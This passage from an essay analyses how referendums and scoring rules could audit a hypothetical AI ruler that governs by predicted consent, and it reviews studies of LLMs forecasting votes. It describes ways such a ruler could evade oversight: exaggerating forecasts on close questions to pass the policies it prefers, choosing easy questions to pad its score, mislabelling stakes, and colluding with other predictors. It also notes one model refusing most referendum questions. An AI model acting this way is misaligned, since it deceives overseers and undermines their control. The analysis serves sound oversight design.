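Auditors can also make important decisions more likely to be selected without guaranteeing a vote on them. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, call large precincts "juicier targets" because a cheat needs fewer of them to change the result. Their example is an Ohio congressional district with 640 precincts, the largest more than twelve times the size of the smallest. If all the precincts were the same size, checking 93 would give 92 percent confidence of catching a fraud that reversed a one-point margin. With the real sizes, checking 93 precincts picked with equal probability gives only 67 percent confidence, because the whole fraud could fit into the seven largest.

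One of their solutions gives each precinct its own chance of selection. For the ruler's audit, let e be a decision's stakes and M the total stakes of wrong predictions that the audit must not miss. At a risk limit of 5 percent, the decision goes to a vote with probability

1 − 0.05^(e/M)

The chance of missing every wrong prediction in a group then depends only on their combined stakes. The audit is as likely to miss one wrong prediction with stakes of 100 as it is to miss all of a hundred wrong predictions with stakes of 1 each.

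Suppose the register has ten grave decisions with stakes of 100 each and 990 ordinary ones with stakes of 1, and M is 100. Each grave decision has a 95 percent chance of a vote, and each ordinary one has about a 3 percent chance. This produces 39 votes on average, fewer than the original 60, and raises the single disaster's chance of selection from 6 percent to 95 percent. But to be certain that wrong predictions held less than 5 percent of the stakes, officials would have to hold votes on 901 of the 1,000 decisions, starting with the largest.

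Someone other than the ruler has to rate the stakes of each decision, because the ruler could mark a dangerous one as trivial. Money is a workable measure for budgets but a bad one for civil liberties, and any single scale will be open to dispute. Thirty-odd votes on ordinary decisions also give a much less precise estimate of the overall error rate than 60 do, so a country that wanted assurance about both high-stakes decisions and the overall error rate would need a separate sample for each.

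Auditors might use a second AI system to guess where the ruler is most likely to be wrong. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with company accounts, using an AI's predictions of which transactions contain errors. Good predictions reduce the work, the method learns to ignore useless ones, and the confidence limits stay valid however poor the AI is. The method divides each result by the item's chance of selection, so an error on a decision with a 3 percent chance of going to a vote would count as about 33 errors.

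### Errors with a common cause

If the ruler has misunderstood tenants, it may get all 35 housing predictions wrong at once. The calculation for the register still holds, because the dice are as likely to land on those decisions as on any others, regardless of why the predictions are wrong.

Causes that act on voting day are harder to deal with. Fifteen questions on one ballot share the same turnout and the same week's news, and a government scandal could push all fifteen towards no. Survey statisticians allow for this clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in a cluster and r is the correlation between their errors. With fifteen questions a day and a correlation of 0.1, 60 votes count as about 25 independent votes, and 25 correct predictions out of 25 are still consistent with an error rate of 11 percent. Holding five questions on each of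 twelve days would raise the number of effective votes from 25 to about 43.

In an extreme case, the number of questions hardly matters. If a ruler predicts perfectly in normal years but gets everything wrong in a crisis, and a crisis comes one year in twenty, its long-run error rate is 5 percent. Sixty votes held in a single year would reveal no errors in nineteen years out of twenty, compared with less than 5 percent of the time if the errors were independent. Six hundred votes in a normal year would reveal no errors either. A clean record from normal years is therefore a weak reason to trust the ruler's predictions in a crisis, when it would probably ask for the most power.

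### When opinion moves

Shekhar and colleagues warn that nobody knows in advance how accurate an AI auditing system will be on a new period's accounts, even if it did well on earlier ones. Similarly, an earlier vote may not predict a later one. Slovenia held an advisory referendum on assisted suicide in 2024 and got a favourable result. Parliament then passed a law, but opponents forced a binding vote, and about 53 percent rejected the law in November 2025, according to Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026), in *The World of Referendums*. In 2021, Swiss voters rejected an electronic identity card scheme run by private companies. In 2025, they accepted one run mostly by the state, with 50.4 percent in favour. The question changed somewhat between votes in both countries, but a forecaster relying on the first result would have been wrong each time.

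The audit has to be repeated, and old evidence should expire. If auditors carried the running score from year to year, a ruler's score could reach 1,000 in three good years and still be well above 20 after three errors in the fourth. A high score over several years shows only that the ruler wasn't bad every year. Resetting the score to 1 each January fixes this, but then 60 votes can never bring it to 20 within a year.

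Using both tests is probably better. A fixed test at the end of the year, such as 124 votes with two errors allowed, would decide whether the ruler keeps its power. The running score would serve as an alarm during the year, so that a ruler with three errors in its first 47 votes wouldn't stay in office until December.

### Sixty votes and the Swiss calendar

No country votes this often. The Swiss vote on an average of ten national proposals a year, according to *Vote Monitor*, published by fög, a media research centre at the University of Zurich. Labud and colleagues put the average for 2015–2024 at 8.7 a year, spread over three dates, with only five in 2025. The Swiss government's *Popular vote on 8 March 2026* (2026) lists four proposals for that day, and there were two more in June.

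At ten votes a year, 59 votes would take about six years, 299 would take about 30, and 2,995 would take about 300. Testing for an error rate of 0.1 percent would take about as many votes as there are in the referendum database that Labud and colleagues use, which covers a little over 3,000 national referendums worldwide since 1791. Even 60 votes a year would exceed the worldwide average of 42.

Local votes show that people can manage more than ten questions a year. The canton of Geneva held fifteen referendums of its own in 2025, so its voters faced twenty questions including the national ones. The Marshall Islands put seven constitutional questions on a single ballot. But fifteen questions on each of four days is far more than either, and if voters stopped reading the questions, their votes would be a poor measure of what the public wants.

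### Letting a thousand people decide

The cryptographer David Chaum has proposed a way to hold many more votes without asking more of each voter. In his *Random-Sample Voting*, a random group of citizens decides each question, and different groups get different questions. Members receive a ballot by post and vote online. Chaum expects them to consider their question more carefully because each person has only one to decide and a vote that carries real weight.

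The draw resembles the one for the audit itself. The election authority shuffles the list of voters and publishes the shuffled list in encrypted form, so it can't change the order later. Public random data from a blockchain then determines which positions on the list receive ballots. The authority reveals the order after the vote, and anyone can check that it sent ballots to the right people. To discourage vote buying, anyone may request a decoy ballot, which doesn't count but which a buyer can't tell from a real one.

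The groups can be small when opinion is lopsided. Chaum allows only a one-in-a-million chance of finding a majority that doesn't exist. Meeting that standard takes about 100 votes at 75 percent support, around 300 at two-thirds, and around 1,000 at 60 percent.

Sixty questions with 1,000 voters each would involve 60,000 people a year. IamExpat's *SVP’s “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote* (2026) reports that 3.3 million Swiss voted in June 2026 on a proposal to cap the population at ten million. With only 1,000 voters per question, an audit with 124 or even 299 questions becomes feasible.

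Voting on every decision in a register of 1,000 would take a million voters, and each Swiss voter would serve about once every three years. A country that could do that might not need a ruler's predictions. They would remain useful for decisions that couldn't wait for a vote, or if the ruler made many thousands of decisions a year, but the case for them looks weak with a register of only 1,000.

### The second layer of sampling error

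With random-sample voting, the audit draws a random sample of decisions from the register and then a random sample of voters from the electorate. When opinion is evenly divided, the result from a thousand voters will typically differ from that of the whole electorate by about 1.6 percentage points, and by more than 3 points about one time in twenty. A ruler whose predictions were perfectly accurate would therefore sometimes appear to be wrong.

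With a five-point margin for error, a group of 1,000 voters would wrongly contradict a perfect prediction of the vote share on only about one in 600 questions. A group of 300 would do so on 8 percent of questions, and a group of 100 on about a third. Small groups can show which side would win a lopsided question, but they are too unreliable for checking vote shares.

A sample is more likely to get the outcome wrong when the vote is close. In June 2026, 52.46 percent of Swiss voters approved changes to the civilian service law. A random sample of 1,000 people who voted would have rejected the changes about 6 percent of the time. The electronic identity law passed with 50.4 percent, and a sample of the same size would have rejected it about 40 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent would take a sample of about 42,000.

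Chaum suggests that organisers rewrite questions that look too close, or discard an unclear result and hold another vote with a larger group. In an audit, organisers can't rewrite the question, because the ruler has already sealed a prediction about the original wording. They can repeat the vote if the rules specify beforehand exactly when that happens. *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (2017) describes another option, in which a random group votes first and everyone else may then vote or abstain. An audit could open the second round only when the first was close, so that the whole electorate would decide the few questions a sample couldn't settle.

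The auditors don't need to be sure of every result, only that enough predictions were right. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) applies the same idea to elections. Officials can confirm that a party won a parliamentary majority without confirming every seat it claims. In simulations that included data from India's 2014 election, this reduced the number of ballots to inspect almost a thousandfold. The method gives each seat a running score and multiplies the lowest scores together. Auditors could show that at least 58 of 60 predictions were right if the product of the three lowest scores reached 20, which would take a score of about 2.7 on each.

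The two layers also have to share the risk limit. If each has a 5 percent chance of misleading the auditors, the total could be as high as 10 percent. Allowing 2.5 percent for each keeps the total to at most 5 percent, but raises the number of error-free votes needed to rule out a 5 percent error rate from 59 to 72.

Selecting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when those who vote differ from those who don't. Suppose half of those selected vote, and they are six points more favourable than the other half. The result will be three points higher than if everyone selected had voted, whether there are a thousand voters or a million. Ordinary referendums have abstainers too, but they may be different people. Someone who ignores most referendums might well answer a personal summons to decide a single question, and might read up on it first. The ruler therefore has to specify in the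 sealed prediction which kind of vote it forecasts, since a thousand people who have studied the question could vote differently from three million who have paid it little attention, even if the sampling were perfect.

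## Decision markets and why every decision needs some chance of a vote

Auditors can measure how accurate the ruler has been by counting its errors, but that doesn't explain why the ruler would try to be accurate, especially about decisions that will probably never face a vote. Economists have studied a similar problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company asks traders how likely each investment is to make a profit, then picks the one with the better forecast. It can pay for accurate forecasts about the investment it made, but it has to cancel all bets on the other, because nobody will find out whether that one would have made a profit. Likewise, when the ruler decides without a vote, nobody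 finds out how people would have voted.

### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule assigns points to a forecast based on the result. It is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives them a lower expected score.

Suppose the ruler states the probability that voters would approve a measure, and loses points equal to the square of its miss. It believes the probability is 70 percent. If it says 0.7, it loses 0.3² = 0.09 points after a yes and 0.7² = 0.49 after a no, so its expected loss is

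0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Saying 0.9 would raise the expected loss to 0.25, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30. Any misstatement adds the square of the gap between the stated probability and the actual belief, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. This strictly proper rule is called the Brier score.

Other sensible-looking rules fail to reward honesty. If the ruler were penalized by the size of its error instead of the square, it would lose 0.42 on average by reporting honestly and only 0.30 by claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Chen and colleagues note that paying a flat $5 for any forecast is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters earn the same whatever they report, so they have no incentive to lie or to take care.

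Even a strictly proper scoring rule can reward a false forecast when forecasts guide the decision. In the energy example, the market puts the chance of a profit at two in three for solar and two in five for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is one in three. Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast for the investment the company chooses. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind, where the trader improved nothing, and the trader earns zero. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the trader considers the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

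### The positive-probability theorem

Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) that honest forecasting is strictly optimal in a decision market only if the decision maker gives every option a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are.

Suppose two forecasters disagree only about one option, which the company will never choose. Their scores depend only on the other options, so any given report earns both of them the same expected score. A report that maximizes one forecaster's expected score therefore maximizes the other's too, and it can't be the honest report of both because their beliefs differ.

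If every option does have a chance, the company can restore the incentive by dividing each score by the probability of the option it chose. An option with probability d then contributes

d × (score ÷ d) = score

to the forecaster's expected total. Every option counts in full, as if the company had tried them all, and steering the choice gains the forecaster nothing. The 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question that they know the assistant is unlikely to pick, unless it counts for correspondingly more.

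Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated both situations with software agents that learned by trial and error. The agents quickly learned to report accurately when the decision maker chose at random, with better-looking options more likely. They learned to manipulate the decision maker when it always took the best-looking option, although its decisions were still often surprisingly good.

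The theorem has a narrow exception for a single forecaster, which matters here because a country has one ruler. The decision maker may rule out an option after certain forecasts, but only if an arbitrarily small change to the forecast could make that option possible again. A law that exempts a whole category of decisions from votes, whatever the ruler predicts, doesn't meet this condition.

### Votes at 6 percent and at zero

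A holdout audit avoids one of the decision market's problems, but not the problem of the untested option. The draw is random and doesn't depend on the predictions, so the ruler can't steer the draw towards questions it finds easy.

Suppose a housing measure has a 6 percent chance of a vote, while the law exempts secret military operations from votes. The ruler thinks the measure and one such operation would each have a 40 percent chance of approval if put to a vote. Auditors divide the ruler's losses by 0.06. On housing, its expected loss is 0.24 if it reports 40 percent and 0.49 if it reports 90 percent. On the operation, its expected loss is zero in both cases, so it can claim overwhelming support without risk and has no reason to find out what people think.

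When every decision has the same 6 percent chance of a vote, dividing the score by 0.06 only changes its units. The division matters when the chances differ, for example because auditors sample grave decisions more heavily. The ruler doesn't need to know the exact probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters only have to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. By the same reasoning, a formal 6 percent chance of a vote on a decision about the army does no good if the ruler expects officials to cancel any such vote.

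Choosing at random is usually hard to justify. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who knows which of two developers is faster can't credibly promise to hire the slower one if a lottery picks them, and Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that people could commit to a random choice if some of the options were bad enough. Holdout referendums are much easier to promise because the random draw hands the decision to voters instead of imposing a bad policy.

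Some decisions are still hard to put to a vote because they are urgent or secret. For urgent ones, officials could act first and hold the vote later. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano's proposal for occasional human consultation, allows the real feedback to arrive long after the decision. The ruler would then have to predict how people will vote later, when they may have seen the decision's results. For secret decisions, a randomly chosen panel could vote under an oath of secrecy. If neither is possible, the ruler shouldn't be allowed to justify the decision by predicted consent, and an elected body should make it instead.

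### Why a tiny chance is not enough

Any positive probability of a vote is enough in theory, but small probabilities make scores volatile in practice. If a ruler honestly reports a 70 percent chance of winning a vote and then loses, its loss is divided by the chance that the decision was selected for a vote. At a 6 percent chance of selection, the result is 0.49/0.06, or about 8 points. At 0.1 percent it is 490 points, and at the 0.001 percent that Christiano mentions it is 49,000. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

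Volatile scores also make it hard to tell an honest ruler from a bluffer. Suppose each of 1,000 measures has a 70 percent chance of approval, independently of the others. One ruler gives each measure a 70 percent chance, and another claims that each is certain to be approved. If the country holds one vote a year, the bluffer gets the better score in 70 percent of years. With 60 votes a year, the bluffer gets the better score in only about two years in a thousand.

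Money payments can grow as the probability shrinks, but a ruler's main penalty is losing power, which can happen only once. An audit can't make that penalty 100,000 times larger to compensate for a vote that almost never happens.

### A ruler that cares about the decision

All this assumes that the forecaster wants only points, but a ruler may care far more about getting its housing policy adopted. Boutilier (2011) studies this problem in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, using the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster gets a kickback if the mayor books the hall.

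Suppose the mayor will book the hall if the chance of rain is above 50 percent, the forecaster believes it is 40 percent, and the kickback for a booking is $200. The mayor pays the forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times the forecast's squared error. Claiming just over 50 percent costs the forecaster about $10 in expected pay but brings in $200. Boutilier's solution subtracts from the pay whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, in this case $200 whenever the mayor books the hall. The forecaster then expects to earn the most by reporting 40 percent.

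The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. Boutilier proves that if she can estimate each of the forecaster's possible gains to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, so a range of $50 limits the gain to $100. He advises choosing experts whose interests are small or match the decision maker's, or who have no choice about giving a forecast. Nobody knows how to bound what a superintelligent ruler would gain from a housing policy, and its interest in how it governs is unlikely to be small.

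*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that may act alone only if they report enough confidence. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the gap between what the system believes and what it reports. A system will therefore exaggerate if acting is worth more to it than the penalty for reaching the threshold. Suppose the ruler needs a 50 percent chance of approval and believes it has 40. The gap is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the ruler will stay honest only if it values one point of Brier score more than 100 times as much as passing the measure. If it believes it has 45 percent, the figure is 400 times. Scoring therefore deters exaggeration least on close questions, where a small exaggeration can change the decision.

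Dividing by the selection probability doesn't solve this. Lovén and colleagues point out that this method corrects a score the designer awards, and that the designer cannot adjust the benefit an AI system gets from acting.

Auditors can detect exaggerated predictions, but detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many referendums. If auditors looked only at whether measures passed, they would need about 265 referendums to distinguish a true 40 percent chance of passing from a claimed 50 percent, and over 1,000 to distinguish 45 from 50. Vote shares are much more informative, which is another reason to score them as well as outcomes. If the ruler's honest predictions typically miss the vote share by two percentage points, auditors could detect a consistent one-point tilt towards the policies the ruler wants after about 45 referendums on those policies.

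Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper also describes a way to avoid forecasts entirely. A company asks one expert to recommend an investment and pays the expert a percentage of the profit, so both want a higher profit and the company can always follow the advice. A government has no measure of popular consent comparable to the profit in a company's accounts, so it needs the votes.

### Several predictors instead of one

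Under some conditions, a decision-maker who consults several forecasters does not need to make random choices. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, consider a lender who asks people in a community how likely their neighbours are to repay a loan. A single adviser could control which loans are made, and therefore which predictions are tested. If several advisers report at the same time and the lender combines their answers, none of them knows which loans will go ahead. Any answer might be tested, so each adviser has a reason to be honest about every borrower, and the lender can simply lend to the best ones.

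The advisers' uncertainty about one another replaces random selection. This works only if their opinions are hard to predict and none of them has too much influence. In one of the paper's two methods, a lender who requires at least a 50 percent chance of repayment needs three or more advisers, each with less than half the total weight.

This doesn't transfer directly to consent, because a lender finds out whether a borrower repays, but a country that passes a law on predicted approval never finds out how people would have voted. The country still needs real votes to check its predictors, however many it has.

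Competition can still help with other problems. Hudson considers a forecaster choosing between an option with a 50 percent chance of success and one with a 25 percent chance. Outcomes with chances further from 50 percent are easier to forecast, so under a common scoring rule the forecaster expects a better score if the decision maker takes the worse option. A ruler could similarly raise its score by filling its register with proposals that nearly everyone supports. Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete and subtracting the others' average score from each forecaster's own. An easy question then helps all forecasters equally, so none of them gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

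This scoring doesn't reward honesty about untested options, so Hudson also suggests choosing an option on which the forecasters disagree. Here, that would mean holding votes where predictors differ most. If three of them put support for a rent law at 40, 55 and 70 percent, a vote would show which was closest. Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real predictors won't. Finding the disagreements would mean opening sealed predictions before the vote, so officials would have to compare them in secret.

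*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) instead proposes scoring forecasts against a stand-in for the real result. An opinion poll on each of the 1,000 decisions would give every prediction a score. But the predictors would then be forecasting polls instead of votes, and the method fails if they collude with whoever supplies the stand-in.

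Replacing the ruler's own forecasts with those of several systems would therefore be an improvement, provided the systems were independent. Copies of one model, or models trained on the same data, could make the same mistake and so never disagree about it. They could also share a goal. If all three predictors aim to get the rent law passed and forecast 60 percent support when the truth is 40, none scores worse than the others. One could score higher by forecasting 40, but it would do so only if its score took priority over the law. The 60 random votes would still be needed to catch errors that all the predictors share, and votes on questions where they disagree would be additional.

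## How well AI systems match real popular votes

No AI system governs by consent prediction yet, but researchers have compared AI answers with many past votes and a few upcoming ones. Although the best scores on past votes are nearly perfect, scores are much lower on upcoming votes, where the test resembles a sealed prediction.

### Forty-eight Swiss referendums

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine AI models the official voter information on 48 Swiss national votes from March 2021 to March 2026. Each model got the questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three levels of detail: a summary, the summary with background, and the full booklet with arguments from both sides. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the short German questions, which left eight models to compare.

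The table shows how often the AI systems' answers to the short German version matched the national result. In the 13 close votes the winning side got 55 percent or less, and in the 27 decisive ones it got more than 60 percent.

| Model | All votes | Close votes | Decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 69.2% | 96.2% |
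| Command A | 79.2% | 53.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 61.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 53.8% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 38.5% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 53.8% | 74.1% |

Barmettler asked the models how they would vote, not how the Swiss would, so these figures do not measure forecasts. *The Invisible Coalition Partner* (Barmettler, 2026), a summary on the author's website, lists them under the question of how well models "predict the popular vote", but a model's own votes can match the majority's even if it cannot predict how the majority will vote. The models also answered only yes or no, so they gave no vote shares to compare with the results.

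Answering no every time would have matched 54 percent of the results on the same votes, because the Swiss rejected 26 of the 48 measures. Grok did barely better, at 60.4 percent. It answered yes on three measures, all of which passed, and no on the other 45.

Following the government's recommendation is a stronger rule. DeepSeek agreed with the government on 41 of the 46 votes it answered and matched the result on 32, so the rule must have matched the result on 27 to 37 of those votes, or 59 to 80 percent. Five of the eight models scored within that range, and GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen scored above it.

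All eight models did worse on close votes, although for GPT-5.4 and Claude the difference depends on a single vote. Command A, Mistral and Grok matched seven of the 13 close votes, about as many as random guessing would, and DeepSeek matched five. A ruler's predictions would matter most on close votes, because it doesn't take a superintelligence to predict that a measure with 80 percent support will pass.

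The language of the question shouldn't affect a forecast of a national result. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of votes, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama answered yes on 65 percent of the measures in German and 94 percent in Italian, so in Italian it can't have matched much more than half the results. The level of detail made less difference, and answers stayed the same on 81 to 96 percent of votes, depending on the model.

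### Did the models remember the results?

Most of these votes took place before the models were released, so the models' training data probably included news reports of the results. Barmettler calls this the most serious problem with the comparison and checks for it by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched 32 of the 40 votes before its release and six of the eight after. Llama matched 30 of 40 before and five of eight after. Neither drop is statistically significant, which Barmettler takes as evidence against pure memorisation.

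The check is weak. Even if Command A had matched only four of the eight later votes, no better than chance, the drop wouldn't have been statistically significant. No other model had as many as eight later votes, so the check provides little evidence about GPT-5.4 and Claude, whose scores most need explaining. Barmettler also argues that a model relying on memory would answer consistently across languages, which Mistral and Llama did not. But the two models that matched nearly every result were also the two most consistent.

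GPT-5.4's score looks too good for a forecast. In eight of the 48 votes, the two sides finished less than three points apart. A forecaster whose predicted shares were typically off by just one point would still call one or two of those eight wrong. GPT-5.4 missed one vote in total, after reading a summary and giving what was supposed to be its own opinion. Memory seems the likelier explanation, though nobody has shown it. (Even at face value, one miss in 48 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent.)

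Comparing a model's scores on votes held before and after its training cutoff can't separate memorisation from forecasting skill, however many votes are included, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for later events even if they have memorised no results. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. The comparison can also miss memorisation, because a model that had memorised the earlier results could score equally well on the later votes if those happened to be easier.

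Even a faint memory of the result is enough to distort an AI system's score. Suppose a system with no memory of the result would give a measure a 60 percent chance of passing, and the measure passed. The squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If a vague memory of the result moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80 percent, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie's model also implies that memory helps most where the result surprised people and the press covered it heavily, as in many close referendums.

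Researchers also can't simply tell a model to ignore what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, with three or four possible answers each. GPT-5 was right on 61 percent of the facts it said it didn't know, compared with about 27 percent for guessing. When the researchers told it to answer as if the date were just before the event, the share of answers it claimed to know already fell from 39 percent to 1 percent but its accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction had made remembered answers look like predictions.

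### What ordinary forecasting achieves

Older statistical methods give some idea of how hard referendums are to forecast. *Forecasting Referendums* (Quinlan, Lewis-Beck and Qvortrup, 2025) models 42 Irish referendums from 1968 to 2024. The model predicts the yes share from economic growth, the main governing party's last election result, whether any party outside government supports the proposal, and whether the proposal changes the electoral rules. Two more variables mark referendums in the 1970s and the 1998 vote on the Good Friday Agreement.

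The model got 86 percent of outcomes right on the data used to build it. When the researchers left out each referendum in turn and predicted it from the others, it got 79 percent right. When they used only earlier referendums to predict each one from 1992 onwards, it got 68 percent right. Irish voters approved 31 of the 42 proposals, so always predicting yes would have been right 74 percent of the time. In the strictest test, the predicted share was off by 11 points on average and by 57.6 points in the worst case, so the model would often fail an audit with a five-point margin.

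Even those tests contain some hindsight, although no computer had memorised the results. The researchers chose the variables after seeing all 42 results, and a forecaster in 1972 couldn't have known that the whole decade would be unusually favourable to yes votes.

SwissRef, an algorithm for predicting Swiss referendums, got 16 of 23 right, or 70 percent. This is in the middle of the accuracy range for simply predicting that voters will side with the government, although that range comes from a different set of votes.

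Polls aren't a reliable benchmark either. A week before Ireland's two referendums in spring 2024, polls predicted that both would pass, but voters overwhelmingly rejected both. For the Swiss votes of September 2025, polls suggested a near-certain yes to the electronic identity law and a close result on abolishing a tax on the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Swissinfo reported that the identity law vote was close and that abolishing the tax won clearly.

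### Predicting individuals and groups

A ruler could also predict each citizen's vote and add up the predictions. Gudiño-Rosero, a colleague and the physicist César Hidalgo, who had proposed such agents, tested the Brazilian "digital twins". The 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes, making 8,719 choices in total. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers and predicted the other half's choices from their age, education, politics and similar details.

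The models were right about 69 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They were usually more accurate than simply assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. They predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives, and graduates more accurately than non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the training data.

Errors in predicting individuals' answers partly cancel out when the answers are added up. A ranking of policies based on real answers from only 5 percent of the participants explained about 30 percent of the variation in the full group's ranking. Adding predicted answers for some of the other participants raised this to about 75 percent.

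Party elections are easier to predict than referendums. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found that AI stand-ins matched 84.5 percent of real voters' choices in two-way US presidential contests. A plain machine-learning model given the same personal details did slightly better. On a budget ballot in the Swiss town of Aarau, where voters chose among many local projects, agreement was only about 6 percent. A referendum has two options, like the presidential contests, but often lacks the party labels that make a voter's choice easy to guess.

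Errors that affect a whole group in the same direction don't cancel within that group. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used two models to predict the votes of thousands of Americans surveyed around the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 85 percent of individual votes and missed the overall Democratic share by only 3.1 points. But it underestimated the Democratic share among men by 10.6 points and overestimated it among Native Americans by 13.5 points, though the survey included only 89 Native Americans. In all three elections, it predicted a gap between men and women about three times the actual size.

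Asking the model again didn't help, because it gave the same answer five times out of five for more than 99 percent of voters. Telling it to represent racial groups fairly made its predictions less accurate, and the error for Native Americans in 2020 roughly doubled. Leaving gender out of the voter descriptions reduced the largest gender error by 42 percent, but leaving out race moved the predicted Democratic share among Black voters from nearly exact to 18.5 points too low.

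A holdout referendum could miss errors like these. If a ruler puts support ten points too low among men and ten points too high among women, its national prediction will still be exactly right when equal numbers of men and women vote. If women cast 60 percent of the votes, the prediction is off by only two points, which is within a five-point margin. In either case, the ruler would pass the audit despite badly misjudging both groups. Ballots are secret, so auditors can't count men's and women's votes separately, but they could make the ruler seal a predicted share for every district and compare those as well. This would mostly help detect errors about minorities who live close together.

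### Forecasts made before the count

Simulations of past elections can get most winners right. In *General Decision Models* (2026), an AI model built to predict decisions picked the winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) in a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election. An older simulation using GPT-4o-mini got 46 right. But the newer model missed the vote share by 6.5 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the older one, so an audit that counted only winners would have favored the model with the larger vote-share error. Simulations can also pick the wrong winner even when the election has already happened. The simulated voters in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) picked the right winner in three South Korean presidential elections but the wrong one in both general elections.

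On 18 June 2026, while voters in the English constituency of Makerfield were electing a member of parliament, researchers had six AI models vote on behalf of simulated residents. Four of the models covered 42,265 residents, and the other two covered a 1 percent sample. The University of Salford reported in *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) that four of the six predicted a win for Reform UK, with predicted shares for the party ranging from 38.5 to 80.5 percent. Labour won with 54.8 percent of the vote, and Reform got 34.5 percent.

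GPT-5.4-mini came closest, with 60.7 percent for Labour, but that is still 5.9 points too high and would count as an error in an audit with a five-point margin. The researchers point out that nobody could have known on the day which model to trust. Picking the best model afterwards can make worthless forecasts look good. If eight models guessed at random on 14 two-way races, the chance that at least one got ten or more right would be 53 percent.

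The most demanding recent test is Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published in November 2026. The firm created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 competitive states and used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how they would vote. Its forecasts, frozen five weeks before the election, correctly predicted the winner in nine of the 14 states, compared with ten for polling averages from the same day. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the AI and 6.4 for the polls, and both overestimated the Republicans' performance.

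Verasight sells surveys, so it has a commercial interest in AI doing badly. It also designed the AI method that lost, and a company selling simulated voters might have built a better one. Freezing the forecasts at least kept anyone from adjusting them to fit the result.

A difference of one race out of 14 is too small to show that polls are better at picking winners. It matters more that both were far less accurate than a ruler would need. An 8.3-point miss in the margin is only about four points in each party's share, which would often fall within a five-point tolerance, but five wrong winners out of 14 is an error rate of 36 percent. These races were selected as hard ones, and a full decision register would include many easier questions.

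The AI was least accurate about young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. It also underestimated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Qi and colleagues found that their models overestimated the gender gap, so no single correction would fix both errors.

### What a far more capable predictor could change

None of these failures shows that a superintelligent ruler would predict badly. Most of the tests gave a model a short description of an imaginary voter and asked what that person would choose. There are already better ways to use the same models. In *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked a model directly for the percentage of people who would choose each answer to a poll question. This was cheaper and consistently more accurate than simulating individual respondents.

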